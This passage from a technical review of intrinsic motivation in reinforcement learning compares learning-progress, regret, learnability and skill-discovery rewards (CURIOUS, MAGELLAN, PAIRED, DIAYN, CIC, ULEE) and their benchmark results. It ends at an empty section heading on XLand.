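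CURIOUS avoids this problem because the network that controls the arm is never rewarded for absolute progress, and the rule that picks modules does not plan ahead. In that setting, absolute progress is a reasonable way to direct practice towards skills that are being lost, but rewarding a planning agent for it would be a mistake.

Even signed progress can be misleading if the system does not measure it on the same material each time. Schmidhuber requires both the old and new versions of a program to be tested on all the data it has observed so far. A measure that covered only the current activity could miss losses elsewhere, and the agent could then earn reward by relearning what it had lost. Oudeyer and colleagues reduced the risk of such losses by giving each region its own predictor. A single network like the one in CURIOUS is more prone to them, but it learned the four modules in about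 250,000 episodes, compared with about 450,000 for a version with a separate network for each.

### Four rewards for competence

Lintunen and colleagues match four meanings of "competence" to algorithms, and these meanings lead to quite different rewards. We can compare them by the reward a robot would get under each for pushing a cube to a target for the hundredth time, long after it had mastered the skill.

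Under the first meaning, which psychologists call effectance, the robot earns reward for having an effect on its surroundings. An example is RIDE, which uses the formula

reward = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √N(s′)

The numerator measures how much the robot's action changed the state, using a learned description φ that leaves out things the robot cannot affect. N counts how many times the robot has been in the resulting state. If each push ends in the same state, the reward for the hundredth push is a tenth of the reward for the first.

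The second meaning is using a skill. DIAYN, for example, rewards an agent according to how easily a second network can recognize the skill in use. The hundredth push can therefore earn as much reward as any earlier one.

The third meaning is performing well at a task. RIG rewards an agent for being close to the goal, so the hundredth perfect push gets the same reward as the first.

The fourth meaning is growth in the strength or range of one's skills. The hundredth push adds to neither, so it earns nothing.

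A single formula can fit several of these meanings, so a reward's name doesn't reliably indicate what an agent will do to earn it. Lintunen and colleagues classify learning progress as both skill use, because it identifies good opportunities for practice, and growth, because it measures improvement. They also use CURIOUS as an example of performing tasks at a suitable level of difficulty.

Few studies have compared these rewards directly. Lintunen and colleagues cite a 2012 paper by Vieri Santucci, Gianluca Baldassarre and Marco Mirolli as one of the exceptions, and say the field needs more work on how different rewards behave in different environments and robot bodies.

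### Predicting progress over thousands of goals

CURIOUS can keep a list of results for each module because it has only a few. Its designers found that it could handle at least ten learnable modules but expected it to fail with many more. Goals written in ordinary language are much harder to track, since there may be millions of them and an agent may never try the same one twice.

Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, addressed this by training a language model to estimate its own chance of success. The agent is a small model with about 250 million parameters. It reads a description of its goal and surroundings and chooses an action. A separately trained copy of the model reads the same description and predicts whether the agent will succeed, learning from the results of the last 5,000 episodes. The system also keeps older versions of this predictor. To estimate progress on a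 goal, it compares the current prediction with an older one:

progress = |predicted success now − predicted success earlier|

The system therefore estimates how much the agent has improved recently and uses that to predict where the agent will improve next. It can make these estimates even for goals the agent has never attempted. When the agent learns to grow one kind of plant, the predictor can raise its estimates for other plants too, because the model represents similar goals in similar ways.

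Gaven and colleagues tested MAGELLAN in a text-based world called Little-Zoo. The agent can pick up objects, water seeds to grow plants, feed the plants to young herbivores, and feed the grown herbivores to young carnivores. Each goal combines an instruction with a set of available objects, which gives nearly 20 million goals. Most are impossible, often for reasons that are not obvious. For example, growing a lion is impossible if there is no water, because the agent must first grow a plant, feed it to a young herbivore, and then feed the grown herbivore to the young lion.

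In the main experiment, the agent had 25,000 goals and 500,000 training episodes. About 80% of the goals were impossible, and about 0.1% involved growing carnivores. An agent choosing goals at random would therefore attempt to grow a carnivore only about 500 times, and it could not succeed until it had learned all the earlier steps.

MAGELLAN reached a success rate of at least 90% on every type of possible goal. Random selection and a system that tracked progress separately for each goal did not. The only other method to succeed used groups of goals that researchers had defined in advance with expert knowledge. It learned faster than MAGELLAN, but it had a large advantage because all the impossible goals were in one group. It could rule them out together, while MAGELLAN had to learn which goals were impossible.

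MAGELLAN's predictions also generalized to goals that the agent had not trained on. Its estimated success rates for these goals differed from the real ones by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for the expert groups. The system that tracked each goal separately had no data on the new goals and predicted a success rate of zero, so its average error was 0.53.

MAGELLAN was least accurate on carnivores, with an error of 0.30, and wrongly treated some of these goals as impossible. Such mistakes could reinforce themselves, because a goal always rated as impossible shows no progress and the agent rarely practises it. To limit this, the system keeps choosing a fifth of its goals at random. The predictor also had to keep learning as the agent did. When Gaven and colleagues froze the language model's original representation of the goals, the agent got no further than growing plants.

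The researchers also replaced all the goals partway through training. When this happened while the agent was making rapid progress on carnivores, MAGELLAN treated the new carnivore goals as similar to the old ones, and the agent kept learning about as well as it did with the expert groups. When the agent was making no progress on any goal, MAGELLAN had no progress to generalize from, and the agent found learnable goals sooner with the expert groups. Progress estimates help an agent continue what it has started learning, but it still needs another way to find its first successes.

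Some newer systems select goals by difficulty rather than by learning progress. Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, gives an agent several attempts at each goal and trains a network to predict how often it will fail on the last few, after it has had time to adapt. The agent then practises goals of intermediate difficulty. In simple grid worlds, this prepared it for new tasks better than DIAYN did, and better than several other ways of choosing goals.

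Difficulty is easier to estimate than progress because it does not require a comparison over time. But a measure of difficulty cannot distinguish a goal the agent is halfway to mastering from one decided by a coin toss. The agent fails half the time at both, and practice can help only with the first. An accurate measure of progress would distinguish them, though an absolute measure based on a few hundred results might not, as the stuck module shows.

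## Curricula that track progress and agents that are paid for it

In CURIOUS, learning progress guides only the scheduler, which picks the learner's next task. Other systems include progress in the learner's own reward, which gives the learner an incentive to seek out situations where it improves. Either arrangement can move a learner from easy tasks to hard ones, so the order of practice does not show which one is in use. The two kinds of learner should behave differently once nothing chooses their tasks for them.

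### A teacher rewarded for its student's progress

Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, treated scheduling as a reinforcement learning problem with an agent of its own. This agent, the Teacher, chooses a task. The Student trains on it for a while and returns a score, which is all the Teacher observes. The Teacher's reward is

r = latest score on the task − score when the Student last practised it

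If the Student's scores on a task are 0, 0.4 and 0.7, the Teacher receives rewards of 0.4 and then 0.3. The intermediate scores cancel, as they do for any signed progress reward, so the Teacher's total reward equals the sum of the Student's final scores on all tasks.

But the "final" score on a task is the one from the last time the Student practised it. If the Student later forgets the task, the Teacher loses no reward unless it returns to that task. Another version of the method for learning from labelled examples avoids this by testing the Student on every task after every step.

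Finding the best possible Teacher would take many complete training runs, and the aim is to train the Student once. Matiisen and colleagues therefore used simple rules. One keeps a running average of each task's recent rewards,

Q ← αr + (1 − α)Q

and usually picks the task with the largest absolute value of Q, with an occasional random choice. Another fits a line to the last few scores and uses its slope. Taking absolute values, as CURIOUS does, improved almost all the rules. Once the Student has mastered everything, the learning curves flatten and the Teacher should return to choosing tasks evenly.

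In one test, the Student had to cross four rooms in Minecraft, separated by walls and lava. Training only on that task produced no progress. An even mix of five tasks, the simplest of which had a single room, produced slow progress. The Teacher did about as well as a curriculum the researchers had tuned by hand. Scheduling mattered less when a network learned to add numbers whose lengths varied independently, because an even mix was already competitive.

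*Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) describes two ways such a Teacher wastes practice. Suppose task B becomes learnable only after some progress on task A. At the start, the Student scores zero on both, so the Teacher splits practice evenly and wastes half of it on B. Later, when the Student has nearly mastered A, small changes in its score still count as absolute progress while B shows none, so the Teacher keeps choosing A.

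### Choosing from a continuous range of tasks

A Teacher with a separate record for each task cannot handle tasks that vary continuously. Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019), in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*, dealt with this using an algorithm called ALP-GMM. Their student was a simulated walker, and the teacher set the height and spacing of the stumps on its track. The algorithm works as follows:

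1. After each attempt, find the most similar earlier track and take the absolute difference between the two rewards. If the walker earned 40 on the old track and 120 on the new one, its progress is 80.
2. Group the last 250 tracks into between 2 and 10 overlapping clusters, according to their height, spacing and progress.
3. Choose a cluster with probability proportional to its average progress, and draw the next track from it. One time in five, choose a track completely at random instead.

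The same settings generate a slightly different track each time, so luck can count as progress, as it can in CURIOUS. Averaging over a cluster does not remove this error.

With stumps up to 3 units high, the standard two-legged walker mastered 39.6% of the test tracks when ALP-GMM chose its training tracks and 18.2% when they were chosen at random. When Portelas and colleagues raised the maximum height to 5, which made many more tracks impossible, the figures fell to 34.3% and 12.6%. For a four-legged walker, which could master nearly all the tracks, random selection worked as well as ALP-GMM.

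On a harder course with 12 settings, ALP-GMM reached 80%, against 68% for a hand-designed curriculum. The hand-designed curriculum had a large early advantage because it started in the right place. On the stump tracks, the hand-designed curriculum eventually focused on the hardest tracks, and the walkers forgot easier ones.

Even a perfect estimate of progress would not always identify the best task. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) show in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* that choosing the task with the fastest expected improvement is optimal if all tasks matter equally, practice on one has no immediate effect on the others, and practice does not change how well the learner will learn later. But curricula are useful largely because the last two conditions fail. For example, crossing one room is worth practising because it helps the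 learner cross four rooms.

Pappalardo and colleagues used a language model to estimate in advance which tasks would help with which others, and whether the learner was ready for them. They combined these estimates with measured progress on 256 goals in Craftax, a game-like world. When the aim was to learn one particular goal, the combined method made substantial progress on some goals where a scheduler using progress alone made little or none.

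### Regret as a measure of what is left to learn

Instead of measuring how fast a learner is improving, a scheduler can estimate how much better it could do. The gap between the best possible return on a task and the learner's actual return is its regret. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, estimated it by training a second learner for comparison. Their system, PAIRED, has three parts: an adversary that builds mazes, a protagonist that the researchers want to train, and an antagonist that attempts the same mazes. The estimate is

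regret = antagonist's return − protagonist's return

The adversary and the antagonist receive the regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. Because the protagonist cannot affect the antagonist's return, it maximizes its reward by doing as well as possible in the maze, and it gets no extra reward for having improved.

Suppose an agent that reaches the goal gets a reward of 1, minus 0.01 for each step taken. If the protagonist fails a maze, the adversary gets 0.90 when the antagonist solves it in 10 steps and 0.60 when the antagonist takes 40. The adversary gets nothing for an impossible maze or one that both agents solve equally fast. It therefore does best by building the easiest maze that the protagonist cannot yet solve, so the mazes have to get harder as the protagonist improves.

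Dennis and colleagues tested the protagonist alone on mazes designed by people. It solved one difficult maze in 40% of attempts and another in 18%. Protagonists trained on random layouts solved neither. When the adversary was rewarded only for making the protagonist fail, which gave it an incentive to build impossible mazes, the success rates were 10% and 0%.

Later systems dropped the antagonist and estimated regret from the learner's own record. One estimate, MaxMC, takes the highest return the learner has achieved on a level and subtracts the return it currently expects. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) compared such estimates with a simulated robot's success rate on 2,500 levels, where it had to find its way using laser distance readings. MaxMC correlated slightly with success rate and not at all with whether the robot could solve a level sometimes but not always.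 Another estimate, based on errors in the expected return, did a little better but gave high scores to many levels the robot had already mastered.

Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the cause is poor prediction of returns, since the robot sees little of its surroundings. If a robot always solves a level but cannot tell in advance that it will, the return it predicts stays below its best return, so the level's MaxMC score stays positive even though the robot has nothing left to learn from it.

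True regret, by contrast, worked well when they could calculate it. On levels known to be solvable, it roughly equals the failure rate, and scheduling those levels by failure rate did about as well as the best method they tested. This suggests that the problem is in the estimates rather than in the use of regret. Their analysis did not cover PAIRED's estimate, which uses the antagonist.

### Why learnability peaks at one half

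The score that Rutherford and colleagues recommend instead is learnability:

learnability = p(1 − p)

where p is the learner's current success rate. They explain it as the chance of a useful success multiplied by the room left for improvement. The formula comes from *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023), by Georgios Tzannetos and colleagues, which derives its scheduling rule from simple learning problems.

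A simple version of the derivation uses a learner with one adjustable number, θ, and a success rate of

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ))

Success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0. A basic reinforcement learning rule called REINFORCE changes θ after each attempt by

η × reward × (slope of log p with respect to θ)

where η is a small step size. The slope is 1 − p, so θ rises by η(1 − p) after a success and does not change after a failure. Successes happen a fraction p of the time, which makes the average change

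ηp(1 − p)

A learner that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from, and one that always succeeds has nothing to correct. Rewriting the score as

p(1 − p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)²

shows that it is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 0.25. At success rates of 10% and 90% it is 0.09. The average gain in the success rate itself is roughly proportional to the square of this score, so it also peaks at one half.

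Learnability, like other measures of difficulty, can stay high on a task decided by luck, so Rutherford and colleagues limit it to tasks with predictable outcomes where the learner either succeeds or fails.

Their scheduler typically runs the current policy on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, trains on a mixture of these and new random levels, and then repeats the search. To test it, they sampled 10,000 solvable levels and found those on which each trained agent did worst. In the single-robot navigation task, all the methods had similar average success rates, but agents trained with the learnability scheduler did better on their worst levels. The additional trials take computing time, and they are practical mainly because the simulators are fast.

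### A separate agent paid to find the learner's limits

PAIRED's adversary is a trained agent with its own reward, so it lies between a fixed scheduling rule and a learner that is paid for progress. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, had already tried a similar arrangement in which the agent that sets the tasks has to carry them out. They gave one simulated body two policies, Alice and Bob. Alice acts for a while and stops. Bob must then either undo what Alice did or, after a reset, repeat it. Their rewards are

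Alice: γ × max(0, t_B − t_A)

Bob: −γ × t_B

where t_A and t_B are the numbers of steps they take. Here γ is just a scaling factor, not a discount factor. If Bob fails, t_B counts as all the time remaining in the episode.

Suppose an episode lasts 80 steps and γ is 1. If Alice sets a task in 10 steps and Bob fails, t_B is 70 and Alice earns 60. If she takes 30 steps and Bob fails, she earns 20. She earns nothing if Bob matches her time. Alice therefore does best with the simplest task that Bob cannot complete.

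Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that in a small, predictable world, this process can settle only when Bob takes the shortest route between any two states. If Bob were slower than necessary on some task, Alice could earn reward by setting it, and Bob could then earn more by speeding up. Once Bob always takes the shortest route, Alice can earn no more reward, and Bob still has a reason to be fast but can't improve his own reward further.

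Matiisen and colleagues' Teacher gets more reward when the Student improves, whereas the reward Alice can get from a task shrinks as Bob gets faster at it. An Alice that planned across episodes might therefore choose tasks that Bob fails and learns nothing from. In the published system, Alice's reward depends only on the current episode, so she has no incentive to do this.

The resulting curriculum became more complex. In a maze with a key, a door and a light switch, Alice first touched no objects, then one, two and three. When the task was to drive a car out of a valley, ordinary training failed completely, while adding self-play worked about as well as two established exploration bonuses.

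Self-play helped less when Bob could become good at Alice's tasks without learning what the target task required. In the maze, for example, Bob had to turn on a light to reach a flag. When the light was usually on at the start of self-play, the version in which Bob repeated Alice's actions did poorly. A later system, *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (2021), also trains Bob to imitate Alice, but only on goals where Bob has failed, since Alice may have reached a goal by an inefficient route.

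### Paying the learner for better predictions

In Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), by contrast, progress goes directly into the learner's own return. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, give the agent one network that predicts the next observation and another that estimates how large the prediction error would have been before the latest update. The intrinsic reward, which is added to the task reward, is

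estimated log error before the update − log error now

The reward is about 0.69 whenever the error halves, whether from 0.2 to 0.1 or from 0.002 to 0.001, because the formula uses logarithms. Random noise produces roughly no reward, since the error doesn't fall.

The reward is negative when predictions get worse, but it covers only what the agent has just observed, so the agent could earn reward by relearning predictions that got worse while it was elsewhere.

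Hou and colleagues tested the method against unlearnable noise, known as the "noisy TV" problem. In the simplest test, a picture of a handwritten 0 always led to the same picture, and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's reward for both transitions fell to zero after about 150 steps. A rival method designed to filter out noise took about 400 steps, and one that rewarded unfamiliar observations continued to favour the random digits.

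They also removed the usual rewards from the valley-driving task and added an action that replaced the agent's view with random numbers. With this action available, LPM covered 67% of the possible combinations of position and speed, more than any other method. Without it, LPM covered 76.5%, while four of the six other methods covered more than 80%. This suggests that LPM did better in the first case because it resisted the noise, since it did not explore this task better in general.

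The reward can also return after running out. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which points are rare, the reward gradually declined, then rose sharply when the agent entered a new area after about 20 million steps.

In all these tests, the agent earned the bonus for better predictions, not for better skills.

### Why a progress reward is hard to read off from predictions

LPM has to keep retraining its networks to measure progress. Large sequence models might avoid this because they can learn in context, meaning their predictions improve when they are given more observations, even though their weights stay fixed. A designer could measure the value of an observation by removing it from the input and checking how much worse the later predictions become.

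Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, proved that no reward of this kind matches information gain on average in every environment. Information gain is how much an observation reduces uncertainty about the hidden rules of the environment. They considered every reward calculated from a finite number of the model's predictions, with any observations included or hidden. For each one, they showed how to construct two environments in which the reward's average value is the same but the information gain differs, so the reward must be wrong in at least one of them.

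The result holds even if the model makes ideal predictions, so a better model would not solve the problem. For the reward based on hiding an observation, they also identified the errors:

average reward = information gain + carry-over − overlap

The carry-over arises because one state helps to predict the next even when the agent has nothing left to learn about the rules. Seeing where a ball is, for example, makes its next position easier to predict without teaching the agent anything new about how balls move. The carry-over is information that later observations would have provided anyway, and it disappears as the sequence gets longer.

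The usual form of learning progress has a different problem. It requires updating the model on an observation and then testing it on that same observation, and in general a designer cannot do this using only the model's predictions.

The carry-over disappears when each result depends only on the agent's action and the hidden rules, as in a series of separate experiments. The reward then approaches information gain as the series gets longer. Elmoznino and colleagues trained policies to choose where to measure an unknown function, with measurements noisier in some places than in others. Policies rewarded for informative observations did as well as policies trained directly on the final test, while policies rewarded for surprise did worse than random choice.

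The proof does not rule out useful progress rewards in other environments, since a reward can be wrong on average and still lead to good exploration. Even a perfect measure of information gain would, like LPM's bonus, reward knowledge of the environment rather than skill at acting in it.

### What remains when the scheduler is gone

Would anything in a trained policy still favour improvement if we fixed its weights and removed whatever was choosing the tasks or calculating the bonus? Each system's rewards suggest an answer, but the published tests mostly measured something else.

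| System | What the policy earned reward for | What researchers tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher-Student (Minecraft) | Its task | Performance on the final task |
| ALP-GMM | Walking efficiently | Share of tracks mastered, with learning switched off |
| PAIRED | Doing well in the maze | Success in new mazes, protagonist alone |
| Learnability scheduler | Reaching goals | Success on new levels |
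| Asymmetric self-play | Completing Alice's tasks quickly, and the target task | Bob's reward on the target task |
| LPM | Its task and better predictions | Exploration during training, and game scores |
| In-context curiosity | Informative observations | Information gathered by trained policies |

The policies in the first five systems earned no reward for progress itself. If training continued without the scheduler, they could still get better at whatever tasks they received, but nothing in their design suggests that they would prefer the tasks that taught them most. The tests are consistent with this lack of preference but do not confirm it, because they measured skill, not whether the policies would choose to practise.

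LPM rewarded its policy for seeking progress, so some of that behaviour could persist after training. But in the published algorithm, the policy chooses each action from its current observation and has no direct information about where predictions are improving. It might keep visiting places that used to be informative out of habit, rather than in response to new chances to learn. Hou and colleagues' exploration tests counted the states visited during training, so they do not show what a fixed policy would do.

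There is better evidence that the policies Elmoznino and colleagues trained learned a tendency to find things out, at least in environments like those used in training. These policies take the whole history of an episode as input, and every episode has a new hidden function or set of rules. They continued to choose informative observations in new episodes, where they could not have relied on remembering which answers were useful before. But they had no other task, so gathering information involved no trade-off.

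An agent can also keep a tendency to improve without any reward for progress. Pappalardo's goal-selection system trains one policy to find difficult goals and another to practise them, then discards the first and tests only the second. The second policy receives no description of its goal. It remembers its earlier attempts and learns to maximize its total reward across all of them, so exploring early can increase its later reward. Its advantage on new tasks extended to some with unfamiliar rules and room layouts. The policy kept a strategy of learning during its attempts, which it had acquired because learning helped it earn task reward.

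## Skills learned before any task is given

Researchers can train an agent on an intrinsic reward alone and give it a task only afterwards, as Pappalardo did. This makes surplus capability easier to measure, because everything the agent learns before it has a task is surplus. Once they give it the task, researchers can check which of its skills help and which it needs but lacks. However, the agent has no task reward to give up before then, so researchers cannot use this method to test whether it would sacrifice anything to gain a skill.

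### Rewarding behaviour that a classifier can recognize

In 2016 Karol Gregor and colleagues proposed Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC), which works as follows:

1. Draw a label z at random.
2. Give the policy the label as an extra input and let it act for a while.
3. Have a classifier guess the label from the first and last states.
4. Reward the policy according to how much probability the classifier gave to the correct label.

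The reward is

log q(z | first state, last state) − log p(z | first state)

where q is the classifier's probability for the correct label and p is the probability of drawing that label. What the policy does with a given label is called a skill. VIC also adjusts p as it learns. As Lintunen and colleagues explain, it becomes more likely to choose skills that have given the agent more control from that starting state.

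DIAYN, short for "Diversity is All You Need", is a simpler version by Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*. It draws every label equally often, and its classifier looks at each state along the way:

reward = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

Suppose an agent moves around a square grid and there are two skill labels, each with probability 0.5. At first both skills wander everywhere, the classifier does no better than chance, and the reward is log(0.5/0.5) = 0. By chance, skill 1 starts to spend 60% of its time in the top half and skill 2 only 40%. Skill 1 now earns log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 per step in the top half and log(0.4/0.5) = −0.22 in the bottom half, so training pushes it upwards and skill 2 downwards. Once the skills no longer overlap, each earns log(1/0.5) = 0.69 per step.

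The skills could also earn this reward by staying still in opposite corners. To prevent that, DIAYN adds a small reward for acting randomly, which makes each skill spread out over its own half.

The agent can keep earning the reward for being recognizable indefinitely, but in this example the reward can't rise above 0.69 per step, so the agent gains nothing by improving a skill that the classifier already recognizes perfectly.

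Eysenbach and colleagues kept the label probabilities fixed because adjusting them tended to leave most skills unused. VIC draws the most recognizable skills more often, so those skills get most of the practice and the others improve little. When the researchers let DIAYN adjust the probabilities of its 50 labels in the same way, the effective number of skills fell about tenfold.

### Running, hopping and falling over

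In simulations using DIAYN, a two-legged "half-cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds and to do flips. A one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive, and a four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many different curves.

Eysenbach and colleagues then scored each skill on the standard task for its body, which rewards moving forwards. Some hopper skills scored at least 1,000, while standard algorithms trained on the task reach 1,000 to 3,000. Other skills made the hopper fall over immediately and scored under 100. No skill made the ant run straight ahead, and none of the ant skills scored above 1,000, roughly what an ant gets for doing nothing, since the task rewards survival and penalizes effort.

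The researchers also tested whether the skills helped with later learning. On all three bodies, an agent that started from its best skill learned the task faster than one that started from scratch. This comparison didn't count the pretraining, and it used only one skill per task. In another test, a second policy learned to choose among the skills. It switched every 10 steps to get the cheetah over hurdles and every 100 steps to guide the ant between waypoints. This policy did better than several standard methods, including one with an exploration bonus.

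### A benchmark for pretraining

The results looked worse in a broader comparison. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021), in *URLB*, introduced the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, which has three simulated bodies and four tasks for each:

- a two-legged walker that must stand, walk, run or flip
- a four-legged robot that must stand, walk, run or jump
- a robot arm that must reach one of four positions

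Each agent trained for up to 2 million steps on an intrinsic reward and then for 100,000 steps on one of the tasks. The comparison covered eight intrinsic rewards, using the same learning algorithm and ten runs per task. Three methods rewarded prediction errors or disagreement between predictors, and two rewarded covering a wide range of states. The other three, including DIAYN, were competence-based, meaning they trained skills the agent could tell apart.

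The best methods reached 40% to 70% of the score of an agent trained for 2 million steps on the task itself. Prediction-based and coverage-based methods did about equally well, and competence-based methods did worse. Pretraining sometimes lowered scores. On three of the reaching tasks, an arm pretrained with DIAYN for 2 million steps scored 31, 11 and 19, while one trained from scratch scored 117, 116 and 94.

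The ranking also depended on how long pretraining lasted. After 100,000 steps, APS, a competence-based method that also rewards coverage, had the highest average on all four tasks for the four-legged robot. By 2 million steps, prediction-based methods were ahead on jumping, standing and walking. Across the benchmark, longer pretraining did not help, or made results worse, in half of the 18 comparisons between groups of methods.

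Laskin and colleagues suspected that the competence-based methods could represent too few skills. DIAYN used 16 labels, and the other two methods described each skill with 4 or 10 numbers. This limit had mattered less when Eysenbach and colleagues tested the hopper, because their episodes ended when it fell. Falling cut off the agent's reward, so it learned to stay upright, and a few labels were enough to distinguish its remaining behaviours. The benchmark's episodes always lasted 1,000 steps, so an agent could use all its labels for different ways of lying on the ground.

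### What CIC changed

A few months later, Laskin, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested part of this explanation in *CIC*. They trained hoppers in both kinds of environment, including one hopper that received a constant reward of 1 per step. When falling ended the episode, this hopper hopped better than the one trained with DIAYN. When episodes had a fixed length, both scored close to zero. So at least some of DIAYN's apparent success with the hopper came from the rule about falling rather than from its reward for distinct skills.

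They also identified a weakness in the reward itself. The quantity that these methods try to maximize, the mutual information between skills and states, can be written in two ways:

H(skill) − H(skill | state) = H(state) − H(state | skill)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty or variety. DIAYN uses the left-hand side, where drawing labels evenly maximizes the first term. The remaining term rewards skills that are easy to tell apart, even if together they explore little. In Belikov's example, an agent starts at the centre of a circle, and its skills can each take a different slice and be perfectly recognizable without moving far from the centre. Adding more skills may only make the slices thinner.

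Contrastive Intrinsic Control (CIC) describes each skill with 64 numbers and trains a network to match skills with the movements they produce. The agent earns more reward the further its latest movement is from the most similar earlier ones, measured in the network's internal representation. In the benchmark, CIC scored 79% higher than APS, the best earlier competence-based method, and 18% higher than the best earlier method of any kind.

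This result only partly supports rewarding competence. The version of CIC that the researchers chose rewards the agent for variety, and skills affect that reward only through how the network represents movements. That representation seems to help, because CIC clearly outperformed an earlier method with a similar reward but no skills. CIC also uses very little of its repertoire on any one task. It tries different skills for the first 4,000 steps, then trains only the best one for the remaining 96,000.

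### Why some skills are never learned

In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) studied an idealized learner that exactly maximizes the mutual information between skills and states. They proved that even this learner's skills generally do not include the best policy for every possible reward, however many skills it is allowed to learn.

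For example, suppose a robot has three actions, each of which sends it to one of three rooms at random. A skill consists of repeating one action:

| Skill | Time in red room | Time in blue room | Time in green room | Difference from the average of A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always A | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.31 |
| Always B | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.31 |
| Always C | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.04 |

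The last column uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The learner does best by using A and B half the time each and never using C, because C is too similar to a mixture of the other two. But if a later task rewards time in the green room, "always C" earns twice as much reward as either learned skill. Giving the learner more labels would only produce copies of A and B.

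In general, every skill the learner acquires is the best policy for some reward, but not every policy that is best for some reward is among the skills it acquires. The learner never needs more distinct skills than there are states. With 10 states and 4 actions, it needs at most 10 skills, while there are about a million ways to assign an action to each state. Many of those would be useless or redundant, but a useful one can be missing from the learned skills.

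Eysenbach and colleagues also proved that the average of the learned skills is the best starting point when an adversary chooses the later task and the agent is penalized for moving away from its initial behaviour. Starting there minimizes the worst-case sum of lost reward and this penalty. An agent that lacks the skill "always C" may therefore still be well placed to learn it. But the proof assumes that the agent can adapt perfectly once it knows the reward, without collecting data.

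Empowerment measures how much an agent can control its future states. If the outcomes of its actions are certain and it can reach eight states, for example, its empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) proved that when the number of states is finite, higher empowerment guarantees a greater ability to adapt to unknown rewards, provided that the rewards are equally likely to point in any direction. If some kinds of reward are more likely than others, a state with high empowerment may not help the agent adapt at all.

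The guarantee can also fail when states vary continuously. An agent that can set a dial to a million slightly different positions has a lot of control, but gains little from it if neighbouring positions earn nearly the same reward. This matters for current methods because, as Ji and colleagues note, empowerment and related measures still underlie leading intrinsic rewards.

### Pretraining on self-imposed goals

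DIAYN remains a common point of comparison, but newer methods can do much better. Pappalardo compared it with ULEE, the system that practises goals of intermediate difficulty. The tests used small grid worlds with four or six rooms, where the agent sees only the 25 squares around it. Objects can change when the agent picks them up or places them next to each other, and some tasks require such a change before the agent can reach the goal.

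In each new world, ULEE's search policy has two episodes to collect possible goals. A goal usually consists of producing a particular number of each kind of object. The system then picks a goal that it expects the main policy to fail between 10% and 90% of the time. The main policy trained for 5 billion steps without seeing any of the researchers' tasks, and the search policy used another 25%.

Pappalardo then tested the policy on tasks from a set of 100,000 that it had not trained on. Within 20 attempts at each task, it reached more than twice as many goals as DIAYN or random behaviour. Over 30 attempts, its average score rose by up to a factor of three without further training of its network. ULEE kept improving as pretraining continued, while DIAYN improved at first and then levelled off or got worse.

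DIAYN had only ten skills in this comparison. It tried each one twice on every task and then used the best one for the last ten attempts, whereas ULEE's policy could change its behaviour after every attempt. The results therefore favour ULEE as a whole, but they don't show how much of its advantage came from its goals. Versions of ULEE with simpler ways of choosing goals did worse, which suggests that the goals also matter.

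Pappalardo also tested both methods on a separate set of standard grid tasks. Each method had one version that considered only the number of each kind of object and another that considered the exact layout, including the agent's position. The table shows average scores, where 1 is the highest possible:

| Task | Random | DIAYN, object counts | DIAYN, exact layout | ULEE, object counts | ULEE, exact layout |
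| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unlock a door | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Unlock a door and pick up an object | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Cross a large empty room | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Reach a goal in a locked room | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

When goals were described by object counts, ULEE became good at unlocking doors. When they were described by exact layouts, it barely learned to unlock doors but did better on average at crossing an empty room, although those scores varied widely across the four runs. This is probably because walking across a room changes the layout but not the number of objects. So how a designer describes goals affects which skills the agent learns, even when no one has chosen a task.

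### Unused skills and missing skills

None of these studies counted how many skills go unused across a range of later tasks. The closest evidence is Eysenbach and colleagues' scores for individual skills, which show that many were useless for moving forwards. But a skill that fails at one task may help with another. For example, when the same researchers had the half-cheetah imitate demonstrations, it copied one of an agent falling on its face.

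Pappalardo's experiment could provide a better count because it tested all ten DIAYN skills on thousands of tasks. A record of which skill did best on each task would show whether some were never useful, but the published comparison reports the agent's performance, not how often it chose each skill.

Researchers have measured missing abilities more directly, by counting the tasks that pretrained agents fail. ULEE's policy earned no reward on 60% of the tasks in two of Pappalardo's three sets, even after 20 practice attempts. Other agents also lacked particular skills. A simulated ant never ran in a straight line, and a simulated half-cheetah could not copy a handstand.

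Some tasks are hard for any method, so a failed task does not always mean that pretraining missed a skill. In another test, Pappalardo trained agents directly on a fixed group of 2,048 tasks for up to a billion steps. On the two harder sets, agents without ULEE pretraining still failed at least 40% of the tasks. Agents that started from ULEE did better but still failed more than 20%.

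## XLand and the limits set by a goal space

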